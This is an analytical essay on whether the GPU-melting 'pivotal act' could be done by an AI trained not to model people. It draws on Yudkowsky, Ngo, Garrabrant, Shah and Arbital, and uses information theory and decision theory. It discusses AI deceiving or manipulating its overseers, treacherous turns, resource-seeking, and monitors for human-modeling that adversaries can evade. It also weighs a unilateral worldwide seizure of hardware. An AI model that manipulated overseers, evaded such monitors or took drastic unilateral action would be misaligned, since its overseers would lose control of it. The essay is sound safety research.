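# Does disabling the world's computing hardware require a model of how people respond?

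## The GPU-melting example and AI that does not model people

The GPU-melting example is a thought experiment from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In it, microscopic machines spread across the Earth and destroy every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train and run large AI models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example to convey how drastic an action would have to be to stop everyone from building a dangerous AI.

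Human-blind AI is a separate idea: an AI for science and engineering that developers train and monitor so that it does not model people. Some writers hope it would be safer than an AI that understands people, and still strong enough to help prevent a catastrophe. Combining this idea with the GPU-melting example is a problem because every GPU has an owner, even though melting GPUs sounds like an engineering task.

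### What makes an act pivotal

The example comes from a written conversation in September 2021 in which Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued about how hard it is to align an AI, which roughly means getting it to do what its makers intend. Yudkowsky began from a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work. Once AGI exists and can scale to dangerous levels, he expects that only a very few actors will have it for, at best, three months to two years. After that, he expects too many people to have it, and one of them to turn its intelligence up far enough to destroy the world. In his view, the first actors therefore have to use their AGI within that period to do something that prevents this, called the pivotal act. He thinks it has to be something people cannot do without such an AI, since otherwise they could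 do it now.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term more strictly than its casual use suggests. Pivotal acts are actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify, because the race to build AGI would continue under the same rules after each of them. The entry compares AI research to dealing through a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad. Dealing 1% more slowly would not be pivotal, but a joker that permanently kept any ace from turning up would be, as would a card that raised the share of red aces among those remaining from 10% to 90%.

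Arbital labels "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will want to stretch its meaning but should not. People seem to have stretched it anyway. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suggests that most people picked up the term from context, many of them after MIRI released the 2021 conversations, and never read the definition.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act includes acts that don't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In one of its examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them decades or centuries to work on alignment while months pass for everyone else. The GPU-melting example belongs to a narrower class of actions large enough to stop anyone else from building a world-destroying AI, for years or for good. People arguing about pivotal acts usually have this narrower class in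 mind.

### A stand-in for an act that nobody has named

Yudkowsky's original wording was "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs". Nanosystems are machines on the scale of molecules, and "open-air" means they work outside a laboratory.

He immediately attached a disclaimer. He thinks any act powerful enough to count falls outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people in politics can discuss without scandal. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which he did not name, and that he talks about melting GPUs because it seems about right for how much power the real act would need and how shocking people would find it. When somebody is appalled, he can truthfully answer that he does not plan to do it. He has since called the example a mild overestimate of the power required, because otherwise, he reasons, burning all the GPUs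 would be the smallest act that suffices and he could no longer disown it.

Yudkowsky also concedes that melting GPUs would be a poor choice on technical grounds. The machines would have to move through the open world and find every GPU without hurting anyone or wrecking vital infrastructure. Their makers would have to get all the complicated details of that world right. He thinks this makes the task needlessly hard to align, and that anyone able to attempt it should do something else.

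He uses the example to test proposals for safe AI. Many sound clever, he says, until someone asks how they would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Then it turns out that the system either cannot do anything so powerful or can do it but is no longer easy to align. Arbital makes the same point with a rock that has "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but useless for a pivotal act.

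The example is awkward to argue about because the GPU plan stands in for an unnamed act. A critic could show that the GPU plan would fail without showing that the unnamed act would, and nobody can check the unnamed act without a description of it. But Yudkowsky says both acts lie outside the Overton window, so the unnamed act would probably meet some of the same opposition from governments and the public. It may not involve any of the difficulties of finding chips all over the planet.

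### Melting the chips once, or keeping them melted

"Melt all GPUs" can mean destroying every GPU that exists on a certain day, or destroying them and then also preventing people from putting new ones to work. Destroying them once causes only a short and costly delay, and Yudkowsky counts only the lasting version as pivotal. In the case he accepts, nanomachines melt all the GPU farms (large installations of chips wired together) and then keep anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That suspends AGI development until somebody decides to lift the ban.

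If every advanced chip factory on Earth disappeared, a generation later people would have rebuilt them and be back in the same position, or algorithms would have improved so much that the leftover hardware was enough for AGI. The world would be different by then, but not obviously better.

Some readers may find this too strict. Someone who expects AGI to kill everybody within six months to two years would be very glad of ten more years, since that is five to twenty times as long to solve the alignment problem. On the card-deck picture, such a delay is pivotal only if researchers would use it to greatly improve the odds. Yudkowsky evidently thinks they would not, at least not reliably, but that is a judgment about alignment research that facts about chips do not settle.

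The distinction affects how much the plan depends on people's responses. A single act of destruction, which Yudkowsky does not count, looks most like pure engineering. It could, at least in principle, be over before anyone had time to respond, and the response would then determine only how long the delay lasts. A ban has to hold for years against people who know about it and will try to rebuild or find things it does not cover. Whoever runs the machines must either deal with these efforts or have designed the machines so well at the start that nothing people try makes any difference.

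### AI that does not model people

A human model, in the broad sense used here, is any representation inside an AI that lets it predict what people will do, want or approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) observed that most safety research relies on such models. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers try to have the AI learn them from what people say, choose and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on powerful AI that does not use human models. They did not claim their case was decisive, but they thought developers should decide early whether their AI will model people, because it should either do so very well or not at all.

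Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's large language models get most of their knowledge from such text and video.

The best-known design along these lines is STEM AI, named after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes how it would work. Developers train the model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure that the model is thinking only about those problems. The training gives the model little opportunity to learn about people, and the monitoring is there in case it learns about them anyway. The design is attractive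 because an AI with no detailed picture of human minds should be much less able to trick the people who check its work.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a looser version, an AI that carries out limited tasks on a user's orders (a "genie") and may model minds only in ways its makers have approved in advance. It could therefore have some crude picture of people, while a STEM AI ideally has none. The entry presents this as one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it capable of something pivotal, because an AI extremely good with material objects and technology could still do a great deal.

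Hubinger mentions protein folding and the development of nanotechnology as uses for a STEM AI, and thinks the economic gains could be huge. He adds that such gains could give the AI's owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to shape what happens next, and that the owner could then invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. He gives this step one sentence in his discussion of STEM AI. He is more worried that a STEM AI might produce powerful new technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. It cannot help with alignment research, because that research involves thinking about people. This is a large part of why the idea needs a pivotal act. If the AI cannot help make the next AI safe, the good it does has to come from what its owners do with its inventions.

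Kumar and Garrabrant also saw this gap. They imagined that an AI had solved atomically precise manufacturing, roughly the technology assumed in the GPU-melting example, and asked, "how do we leverage this solution to produce a good (or better) future?" They found no obvious answer. Giving a few people, or everybody, access to a superintelligent engineer does not by itself produce a future that anyone wants.

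In a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant, who favours the idea, gave a moderate probability that AI without human models is significantly easier to align. He gave only a "small but non-negligible probability" that such systems could be used to save the world, but he thought that was enough to justify a lot of attention. Shah was more doubtful. He granted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows that an AI can do excellent scientific work in one field without learning from people how to reason. But he would probably bet against anyone training good general scientific reasoning that way, since learning it from humans is so much easier. A sceptical commenter on Arbital's entry goes further, arguing that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and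 will probably cause trouble in some other way.

Yudkowsky has connected the two ideas, though not quite in the form at issue here. In the conversation with Ngo, he said that "engineering nanosystems" was lethally dangerous work for an AI, but less dangerous than having it "model human psychology in tremendous detail". He later described the kind of project he would prefer, in which an AI thinks only about nanotechnology and one application of it, and an alarm goes off if it starts to think about minds at all, human or artificial. The application he had in mind was the simpler act that he does not name. He expected the project to fail, though he gave it somewhat better odds than the alternatives.

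### Where people come into the plan

Suppose an AI that does not model people has produced a sound design for machines that can find and melt GPUs. Four issues remain, and each depends on what people do.

Concealment includes keeping the plan secret until it begins, if that is necessary, and any attempt by owners to hide their chips once it has begun. Countermeasures are whatever people do to keep building AI despite the machines, such as switching to other kinds of chip. Political reaction is how governments, companies and the public treat those responsible, which could mean anything from arrests and seizure of the AI to war. Deployment logistics is the work of building the designed machines and putting them in place, which requires money, premises, and cooperative suppliers and staff.

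Together these make up the strategic layer of the plan, the part that deals with people. The developers of a human-blind AI have done their best to ensure that it cannot supply this layer. The obvious candidates to supply it are the operators, who set the AI's task, check its output and decide how to use it. Yudkowsky counts whatever the operators must do before and after the act as part of the act's difficulty.

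Two questions remain. Can the act succeed if nobody anticipates concealment, countermeasures, political reaction and the logistics of deployment? If somebody has to anticipate them, can human operators do it without losing the safety that was the reason for using an AI that does not model people?

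## What counts as modeling human responses

Whether the plan needs a model of human responses depends on what counts as one. The possibilities range from an AI that produces designs without considering people at all to one that can persuade a minister to sign something. Most of what the strategic layer needs lies between these extremes, and some of it is closer to engineering than it sounds.

### Five grades of human model

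At least five different things go by the name of modeling people:

1. Ignoring people. The AI's design deals with chips, air and metal, and nothing in it would change if the Earth were uninhabited.
2. Knowing where people are, so as not to hurt them. The machines can tell a hand from a circuit board and keep away from it.
3. Knowing what people could do. The AI can list the moves open to chip owners and governments, such as rebuilding the factories, with no opinion about which they will choose.
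4. Predicting what people will do. The AI puts odds on those moves.
5. Knowing people's psychology well enough to persuade or deceive them. The AI could work out which announcement would keep a frightened government from retaliating.

The broad definition of a human model given earlier literally covers only prediction and psychology, but the boundaries are blurry. A machine that keeps clear of a walking person has to predict where that person will step next. Some questions about what people could do are technical, such as whether a different kind of chip could do the same calculations. But whether a company could keep a new factory secret for three years depends on how well its employees keep secrets.

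The danger grows unevenly from one grade to the next. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, worry about an AI that breaks into secure systems, hides its intentions or manipulates its overseers. A good psychological model makes all of these much easier, because the AI can infer which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Knowing where people's bodies are helps very little. Predicting what people will do seems to deserve more suspicion than its place in the list suggests, because an AI that can forecast a government's reaction to each of three announcements can also pick the announcement that gets the reaction it wants.

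Arbital's behaviorist genie, an AI that may model minds only in approved ways, has a limit somewhere in this list. The entry also considers a higher limit for modeling the programmers, so that the AI could understand some of what they intend but not enough to manipulate them. To enforce any such limit, developers would have to detect every attempt by the AI to model people, including indirect attempts to model things that people partly affect. In the GPU-melting example, people partly affect nearly everything worth predicting once the machines are at work, from the price of silicon to a city's power consumption. Human monitors will not keep up if they have to approve each new subject by hand and the AI comes up with one every second.

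### Mutual information as a measure

In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah suggested rating how much an AI models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. His main claim was that an AI's place on the scale depends mostly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. An AI that does physics can stay low on the scale even if people train it, while selling things requires more human modeling.

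Garrabrant got Shah to qualify this claim. If people judge only the AI's results, their feedback need not contain much information about people. If they also judge how the AI reached those results, which both men thought important for safety, the AI will learn a good deal about the judges. Shah guessed that this extra feedback might increase the amount of information about humans in a physics AI tenfold, a number he said he had made up. He guessed that the increase might be perhaps 1% in an AI for sales or marketing, which would already contain a lot of such information.

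In the GPU-melting example, Shah's claim implies that "Design a machine that melts this kind of chip" is low on the scale. "Design machines that will stop people from networking chips for the next ten years" is higher, even if the same engineers give the same sort of feedback, because the problem includes people's efforts to get around the machines.

Garrabrant cared more about whether anyone can detect that an AI is modeling people than about how much it does so. He thought that after twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that thinks about humans in order to manipulate them from one that does so for legitimate reasons. This is a reason to ban all human models rather than permit, say, a list of what people could do and forbid a forecast of what they will do. A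 narrower ban would make the AI more useful, but overseers might be unable to enforce it.

Garrabrant's rough idea was that a detector would look for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out Y, and H(Y | X) is the average number still needed once you know X. Suppose X is the AI's internal state and Y is what a chip owner will do. If finding out Y takes ten questions on average without knowing X and seven with it, X and Y share three bits of information.

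Kumar and Garrabrant had explained why they would like this quantity to be low. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the result. If the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing, a design that looks good probably is good. If it does know, the design may be good or may only be suited to passing inspection, just as a student who has studied past tests can score well without knowing the material.

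However, mutual information is far too broad a test for human models. An AI that knows when the sun rises in Oslo has some information about when people in Oslo get up. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, objected that mutual information was too low a bar and proposed conditioning it on physics and other background facts about the universe. The formula becomes I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z), where Z is the background. Once Z includes the time of sunrise, knowing it no longer counts, but knowing that a particular engineer sleeps until nine still does.

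The amendment helps, but the measure is still hard to use. Garrabrant wanted the actual test to use what he called logical mutual information, which he said nobody had yet invented, rather than ordinary mutual information. Hobson thought ordinary mutual information might be enough, because human psychology is the result of so many chance events that nobody could derive it from physics, so an AI that had this information must have got it from people. Garrabrant replied that nobody can compute mutual information for a system of this size. It also requires a probability distribution over the things being compared, and there is no obvious one for one particular AI and one particular human species.

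A useful AI is also unlikely to score zero. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them, especially if they stand in for problems that people care about. An AI whose operators ask for a machine that melts GPUs already learns from the request that somebody wants GPUs melted.

Another difficulty is that data can contain information that an observer can't extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, mutual information, the messages contain a great deal about an opponent's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decode them, but to anyone else they look like noise. Xu and colleagues choose a family of prediction methods that the observer can run, then measure how much X (here, the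 messages) improves the best prediction of Y (the plans) that any method in the family can make. If the family contains every possible method, the result equals mutual information.

This is closer to what the developers of a human-blind AI care about, which is whether the AI can use the information it has. But computation can create usable information, as decoding a message does. An AI might be unable to infer anything about people from years of electricity-use records until it has more time to think or a better method. Testing the AI now would therefore not settle what it could work out later.

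Researchers have some experience with a much easier version of the problem. Garrabrant compared it to making an AI that assigns credit scores ignore race. Developers check whether a second program can recover an applicant's race from the scorer's internal representation, and train the scorer until the second program fails. Xu and colleagues tested such methods on three common fairness data sets. The methods hid the sensitive attribute from the class of program used in training, but other classes could still recover it.

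*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) finds that existing erasure methods are still vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries, which are programs that look for patterns more complicated than a weighted sum. It offers a method meant to resist them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that with earlier nonlinear methods, nobody can be sure whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover. It proposes a method with guarantees under stated conditions. All this work concerns single attributes, such as gender, for which researchers have labels. They have no such labels for "thinking about people", so Garrabrant was probably right to say that a detector for human models would have to be much better than the credit-score kind.

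### What a planner needs to know

The way the planner chooses a plan determines how high on the scale the plan has to go. Here x is a plan, y is the way people respond, and U(x, y) is how good the outcome is when people respond to x with y.

In the easiest case, some plan a is at least as good as every alternative whatever people do, that is, U(a, y) ≥ U(x, y) for every plan x and every human response y. The planner can then choose a without a human model. Someone still has to establish that the inequality holds for every y, and the most convincing way would be to show that people's responses make no difference. The alternatives must also include doing nothing. Otherwise the planner learns only which way of melting GPUs is best, and even the best way could start a war and be worse than not acting.

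When no plan is best against every response, worst-case planning picks the plan whose worst outcome is best, which is the x that maximizes the minimum of U(x, y) over all responses y. Statisticians call this the maximin rule, or minimax if they count losses, and Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions around it in the 1940s. The planner needs to know which responses are possible, but not how likely each one is. Forecast-based planning instead maximizes the expected value of U, which requires a probability for each response. These probabilities may differ from plan to plan.

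The Stackelberg game, a model from economics, fits the GPU case rather well. A leader moves first, and a follower sees the move and chooses the reply that suits the follower best. The leader predicts the reply r(x) that each plan x would provoke, then chooses the plan with the highest utility for the leader, U(x, r(x)). Predicting these replies requires knowing what the follower wants, so the leader needs a human model in the full sense.

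Worst-case planning gives the same answer as a Stackelberg game in which the follower wants only to make the leader's outcome as bad as possible. The planner treats people as pure opponents and so doesn't have to learn what they want, but most chip owners are not pure opponents. An owner may give up on AI and sell the building, and a government may come to support the ban.

This example uses invented numbers for how many years each of two plans would delay the building of a dangerous AI. Plan A destroys the hardware once. Plan B destroys it and keeps suppressing new hardware.

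| | People accept it | People rebuild | People hide equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Plan B | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Plan A is better if people accept what has happened, and plan B is better if they resist. The worst outcome is 1 year under A and 3 years under B, so a planner who prepares for the worst case would choose B.

Suppose that acceptance and rebuilding are the only possibilities, and that the probability of acceptance, p, is the same under either plan. Plan A yields 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p years on average, and plan B yields 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p. Plan A yields more years on average when p is above 2/3.

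A planner who knew the response in advance could do better than either. The value of knowing it is

E[max U] − max E[U]

where max means choosing the best plan and E means averaging over responses. In the first term the planner learns the response and then chooses. In the second the planner has to choose first. At even odds, a planner with foreknowledge would pick A when people are going to accept (10 years) and B when they are going to rebuild (6), for an average of 8. Without it the best choice is B, with an average of 7. Foreknowledge is worth one year.

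This value is also the most that any forecaster, human or AI, could add to this choice. It peaks at 1⅓ years when p is 2/3, where the two plans are equally good, and falls to zero when the response is certain, because a forecast helps only if it might change the decision.

The forecast can also be fairly crude. If the table includes hiding again, and the odds of each response are still the same under both plans, B is better whenever the probability of acceptance is below 1/2, and A is better whenever it is above 2/3, however the remaining probability divides between rebuilding and hiding. The planner needs to know more only when the probability of acceptance falls between those two figures. A planner who is confident that most governments would fight back could choose B without knowing anything about how ministers think.

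That changes if the choice of plan affects the odds. Suppose people would accept plan A's single act of destruction, since it is over, but would hide equipment from plan B's machines, which never leave. Plan A then yields 10 years and plan B yields 3. A worst-case planner still picks B, giving up seven years to guard against responses that A would not have provoked. To avoid this, a planner has to predict how people would react to each plan, which is well up the scale.

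### The response nobody listed

Worst-case planning has a weakness, which is that its choice depends on which responses the planner lists. It still looks like the natural method for an AI that does not model people, since it considers only what they could do. Suppose the planner overlooked one response, in which people redesign their chips so that the machines no longer recognize them, and this response yields 1 year under plan A and 0 under plan B. B might do worse because its machines work slowly, and the new chips come into use before the old ones are gone. Once this response is included, the worst outcome under A is still 1 year, but under B it drops from 3 years to 0, so worst-case planning now picks A.

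Adding one entry, the redesign, reversed the decision, and would have done so however unlikely the redesign was. If a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, again the same under both plans, it would shift the comparison between A and B by less than three weeks. A forecaster can also overlook the redesign, but the omission matters little if the redesign is improbable. If it is likely, both methods go wrong when they omit it.

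If the planner includes every response that physics permits, to be safe, the worst outcome of every plan soon becomes zero years, because adding responses can lower a plan's worst outcome but never raise it. The worst-case rule then no longer helps to choose between plans. So the planner has to strike out some responses as too expensive, too slow or too far-fetched, and calling a response too far-fetched is a forecast about people. Worst-case planning therefore tends to need some prediction, which is harder to see because it happens while the planner is drawing up the list.

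How much this hurts a human-blind AI depends on which responses it can't predict. The redesigned chip is a technical idea, and an AI very good at chip design might think of it sooner than its operators would. It is less likely to think of a government seizing the operators' laboratory, or of a treaty that makes further suppression unnecessary. Even states with human strategists have met unforeseen responses after destroying or withholding an opponent's equipment.

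### Reasoning about opponents without knowing people

An AI can be good at defeating opponents without knowing anything about humans in particular. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, takes in no human data, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It starts with the rules and becomes better than any person by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues use it to criticize the standard measures of information, by which it seems to have learned almost nothing. A detector that looked for information about people would presumably find very little in AlphaZero, even though it can beat people at these games. However, AlphaZero has a complete list of legal moves, and nobody has one for the GPU-melting example.

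An audience member raised a similar point, asking Garrabrant and Shah on which side of the line they would put decision theory, the general study of how agents should choose. An AI that understood agents might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human, since knowing they were agents would be enough. Garrabrant said that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. He worried more that an AI may have to think about agents to do anything very powerful, which he thought would doom a lot of plans. Shah broadly agreed that anyone who wants to exclude reasoning an AI could use against its makers should probably exclude reasoning about agents too.

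Shah also doubted that a sufficiently intelligent AI would stay ignorant of people. If it has goals, it will probably want resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including humans. He mostly accepted the safety argument for systems somewhat smarter than people but found it much less reassuring for far smarter ones. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever either.

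This is a particular problem for worst-case planning. An AI that searches for the most damaging reply to its own plan is reasoning about an opponent, even if it has never learned anything about humans. If the developers forbid that reasoning too, the AI cannot do worst-case planning, and the operators have to think of the responses themselves.

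## The case that engineering alone is enough

If a plan would succeed whatever people do, nobody has to list or forecast their responses. If an AI could design machines capable of carrying out such a plan, the GPU-melting example would need little more than a human-blind AI, and very little of the strategic layer would remain. Garrabrant and Yudkowsky have each argued for part of this view, both with heavy reservations.

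### Garrabrant's three-part claim

In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested that developers might be able to build a general AI that only solves physics problems, that this might be safer than building one that models people, and that such an AI might be enough to save the world. He put moderate odds on it being safer and small odds on it being enough to save the world, and said only "maybe" about whether developers could build it.

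The idea works only if all three claims are true, so it cannot be more likely to work than the least probable claim is to be true. If the claims were independent and had invented probabilities of 50%, 50% and 10%, the chance that all three were true would be 2.5%. Someone with a better plan would ignore an idea with those odds, but Garrabrant did not think he had any plan that was likely to work. Shah was more pessimistic about each claim, "but not by much". He differed mainly in seeing another path, in which AIs learn from human experts who have AI helpers, which he guessed was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

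Keeping an AI from learning about people also carries a safety risk. An AI that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to discover how through a long search, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolution. It may then reason in an alien way that its developers can't follow. An AI that learns from people is less likely to have this problem, but it absorbs information about them, so its overseers can no longer simply forbid it to think about humans. Garrabrant thought the two risks differed in kind and was not sure which was worse. Neither approach satisfied him, so he wanted researchers to keep exploring both.

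When the audience asked how to build such a system, he pointed to programs that learn Go by playing against themselves. Developers might turn practical problems, such as how to build a quantum computer, into mathematical ones that an AI could practise on in a similar way. Hobson suggested a general solver of differential equations. Garrabrant admitted he did not know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

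### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

Yudkowsky prefers a narrower version of the same idea, an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and a single use for it. Its makers add the alarm for thoughts about minds and also try to make the AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and switch it off.

He proposed this as an alternative to a group of AIs that watch one another for signs of deception. These AIs would have to think constantly about other minds, and about deceit in particular, which he would much rather a powerful AI knew nothing about. He guessed that the nanotechnology project would be much safer.

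He picked nanotechnology because he thinks that physics allows it and that it would be powerful enough to overturn the existing situation. Living cells already contain molecular machines, but these are folded proteins held in shape by fairly weak forces. He expects machines with strong chemical bonds throughout to outclass bacteria as aircraft outclass birds.

One reader of the proposal asked how anybody could know that an AI can design the technology for a pivotal act without thinking about minds. Another argued that the published research on the nanoscale, which comes from different laboratories with different equipment, does not contain enough information for even a superintelligence to skip the experiments. Building working machines would therefore take many intermediate steps and a great deal of labour, probably by robots. If that is right, the plan involves people before there is a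 design, because somebody has to run the laboratories, pay for them and tell the suppliers what they are for.

### Inventing nuclear weapons in 1800

The engineering-only view has to answer a question from Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher. An AI that cannot deal with people seemed to him unable to take over the world or solve alignment, so he asked Garrabrant and Shah for a plausible story in which such an AI helped. Garrabrant had no good story that used today's physics. But he could imagine a universe in which cracking a single code unlocked unlimited computing power, which people could then use to run something much safer than the AIs they know how to train. He concluded that whether science alone is enough depends on what the physical world permits, and that nothing about how intelligence works rules it out. Shah said he would bet against it, though he thought 99% confidence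 was probably a bit too high.

Ben Pace, who was reading out the audience's questions, was more hopeful. He imagined somebody inventing nuclear weapons in 1800 and thought he could tell various stories in which technology that far ahead of its time, "not even just weaponry", helped strategically. The example fits the engineering-only view because nobody in 1800 had a defence against such a weapon, or enough physics to understand what had hit them, and its inventor would not have needed to understand Napoleon's character in depth. A superhuman engineer might gain a similar lead over everyone alive today.

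Shah replied that it was hard to tell the story unless the inventor was already a big power. Hobson imagined having a magic map that would blow up any city he pressed on, and could not see how to take over the world with it, with or without massive collateral damage. Pace agreed that the straightforward story sounded fairly unethical, but suggested that the inventor might instead provide so much value that they ended up more or less in charge. Joe Collman, also in the audience, thought this missed the hard part, since whoever took over would still have to make the world safe from AI.

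Hobson's map is a better objection to Pace's inventor than to the GPU plan. A bomb gives its owner lasting power only if other people believe the threat and obey, whereas machines that melt chips don't need anyone's obedience. Shah's reply is at least partly about logistics. An inventor in 1800 would have needed mines, factories and thousands of workers, which are hard to get without a state. The machines in Yudkowsky's example copy themselves, so they would need much less of this once the first ones exist.

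Collman's objection applies fully to the GPU plan. Melting chips, even for decades, makes no progress on the alignment problem, and a human-blind AI can't work on it. Hobson mentioned using nanotechnology to run sped-up computer copies of AI safety researchers, much as in Arbital's example. That would address the objection. It also fits the engineering-only view much better than melting GPUs does, because it takes nothing from anyone and so gives people less to resist.

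### Technology that works whatever people do

Pace's example relies on an argument from overwhelming capability. If a technology achieves its result no matter how people respond, nobody needs to predict their response.

The argument is that the planner faces the easiest case from the previous section, in which some plan a is at least as good as every alternative under every response y. Decision theorists call this dominance. If a dominant plan exists, the conclusion follows, because no forecast of how people respond could lead to a better choice.

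However, "works whatever people do" is a slightly different condition. It requires only that U(a, y) ≥ s for every y, where s is the level that counts as success. Suppose the machines guarantee twenty years without dangerous AI, while governments, if left alone, might agree on a ban that lasts fifty. The machines work under every response, but they are the wrong choice if governments would have agreed on the ban, so the planner needs to know how likely that was.

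Yudkowsky would answer that no such agreement is coming. He expects somebody to destroy the world soon after AGI spreads, so almost any plan that reliably prevents this is better than waiting. That largely closes the gap between the two conditions, at least when the choice is whether to act at all. But his answer depends on a forecast of how many people will have AGI, how reckless the worst of them will be, and what governments will fail to do. Engineering could still be enough for the AI, since Yudkowsky makes the forecast and the AI never has to, but someone has still modeled human responses.

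For a lasting ban, the machines would have to keep working in spite of what people do, as a bank vault does on a small scale. A vault's builders find out which tools exist and how long the walls hold out against each one. This tells them what burglars could do, without their having to study how burglars think or predict who will attack and when. They could even define the threats in purely physical terms, as any tool that delivers less than a certain amount of heat or force, and then they wouldn't need to consider burglars at all. A human-blind AI could work to a specification like that. This is probably the most promising version of the view, because it turns a question about human choices into one about materials.

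Its weakness is that the specification covers a device, whereas dominance is a property of a plan. The AI can show that a machine works under all the listed physical conditions, but that does not show that the plan works whatever people do. The plan also depends on who builds the machine, who gives the order and when, and whether anyone stops them first. Arresting the operators before they had built anything would defeat the plan, even if the design were sound.

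Garrabrant's first claim, about building an AI that does advanced science, is about designing things, while his claim about saving the world is about using them. Success at designing things would be only weak evidence of success at using them.

### Whether such an AI would notice people

Only an extraordinarily capable designer could make machines that overcome every human response. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could be capable enough to invent nanotechnology and still think too shallowly to notice people. Their main example of shallow thought was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which Yudkowsky saw as mostly rearranging what it had read. He described deep thought as discarding the generalizations behind earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question and working out which questions to ask. It has to succeed in unfamiliar fields where simulating a billion training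 examples would take too much computation.

Yudkowsky thinks science takes some shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and does not work if any kind is missing. He doubted that anybody would find a way to invent nanotechnology by shallow steps alone before AI learned to think deeply. If an AI is powerful enough to take the deep steps, he asked, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" There is no obvious reason why an AI that can question assumptions and find out what matters in unfamiliar territory would do so only in chemistry. If it wondered why its experiments always pause at weekends, for example, it would already be close to discovering its operators.

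Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems. If there were too few simulations to learn from, for instance, they might train another narrow system to help supply them. Yudkowsky replied that there would be too few examples to train that system either. He thought AlphaFold lacks both the concepts needed for nanotechnology and the machinery to invent or use them. He did not rule out training an AI on scientific papers until it produced credible ideas about nanotechnology, but he thought that in practice developers would probably have trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness" by then.

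Yudkowsky could imagine an AI that does science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, although it would surprise him very much. Ngo predicted that shallow thought would be enough for mathematics, as it was for Go, and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science. Ngo also wondered whether scientific insight might come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's consequences in the real world. Yudkowsky rejected this, arguing that flashes of insight come to people who were already looking in sensible places.

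This is in tension with Yudkowsky's own nanotechnology project, which needs a kind of AI he doubts. The two are consistent, since the project includes an alarm and he expects the project to fail anyway. But the tension suggests that specializing an AI would not automatically keep it ignorant of people, and that developers would have to enforce that ignorance.

Shah doubted that a far smarter AI would stay ignorant of people. An AI that knows nothing about people seems safe because it lacks the model of its makers needed for a successful treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win and then turns on its makers. But a far smarter AI might acquire that model very quickly. At that level of intelligence, Shah was "way more scared" of AIs that started out ignorant of people than of AIs trained with human feedback, because developers can at least hope they have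 taught the latter to try to help.

The two halves of the engineering-only view are therefore in tension, because the argument from overwhelming capability favours an AI that is as capable as possible, while the safety argument favours one that is only a little smarter than people. The view holds only if it takes less capability to design machines that work whatever people do than it takes to start working out what people are like.

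Nobody knows where either level is. Garrabrant offered a deliberately silly plan to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and said it probably needed an AI far above the range in which Shah felt comfortable, "or maybe not". Shah had no good model of those scales either. Capability is also not a single quantity. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any human without knowing that humans exist, so in a narrow enough field N could be out of reach. Yudkowsky in effect holds that inventing nanotechnology is too broad for this to apply.

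### Scientific AI in 2025 and 2026

AlphaFold is still the best example of a narrow system doing first-rate science. DeepMind trained it on protein sequences and laboratory-determined structures, so little in its training would have taught it about people. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company has since dissolved the team, which had largely achieved its goal. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them.

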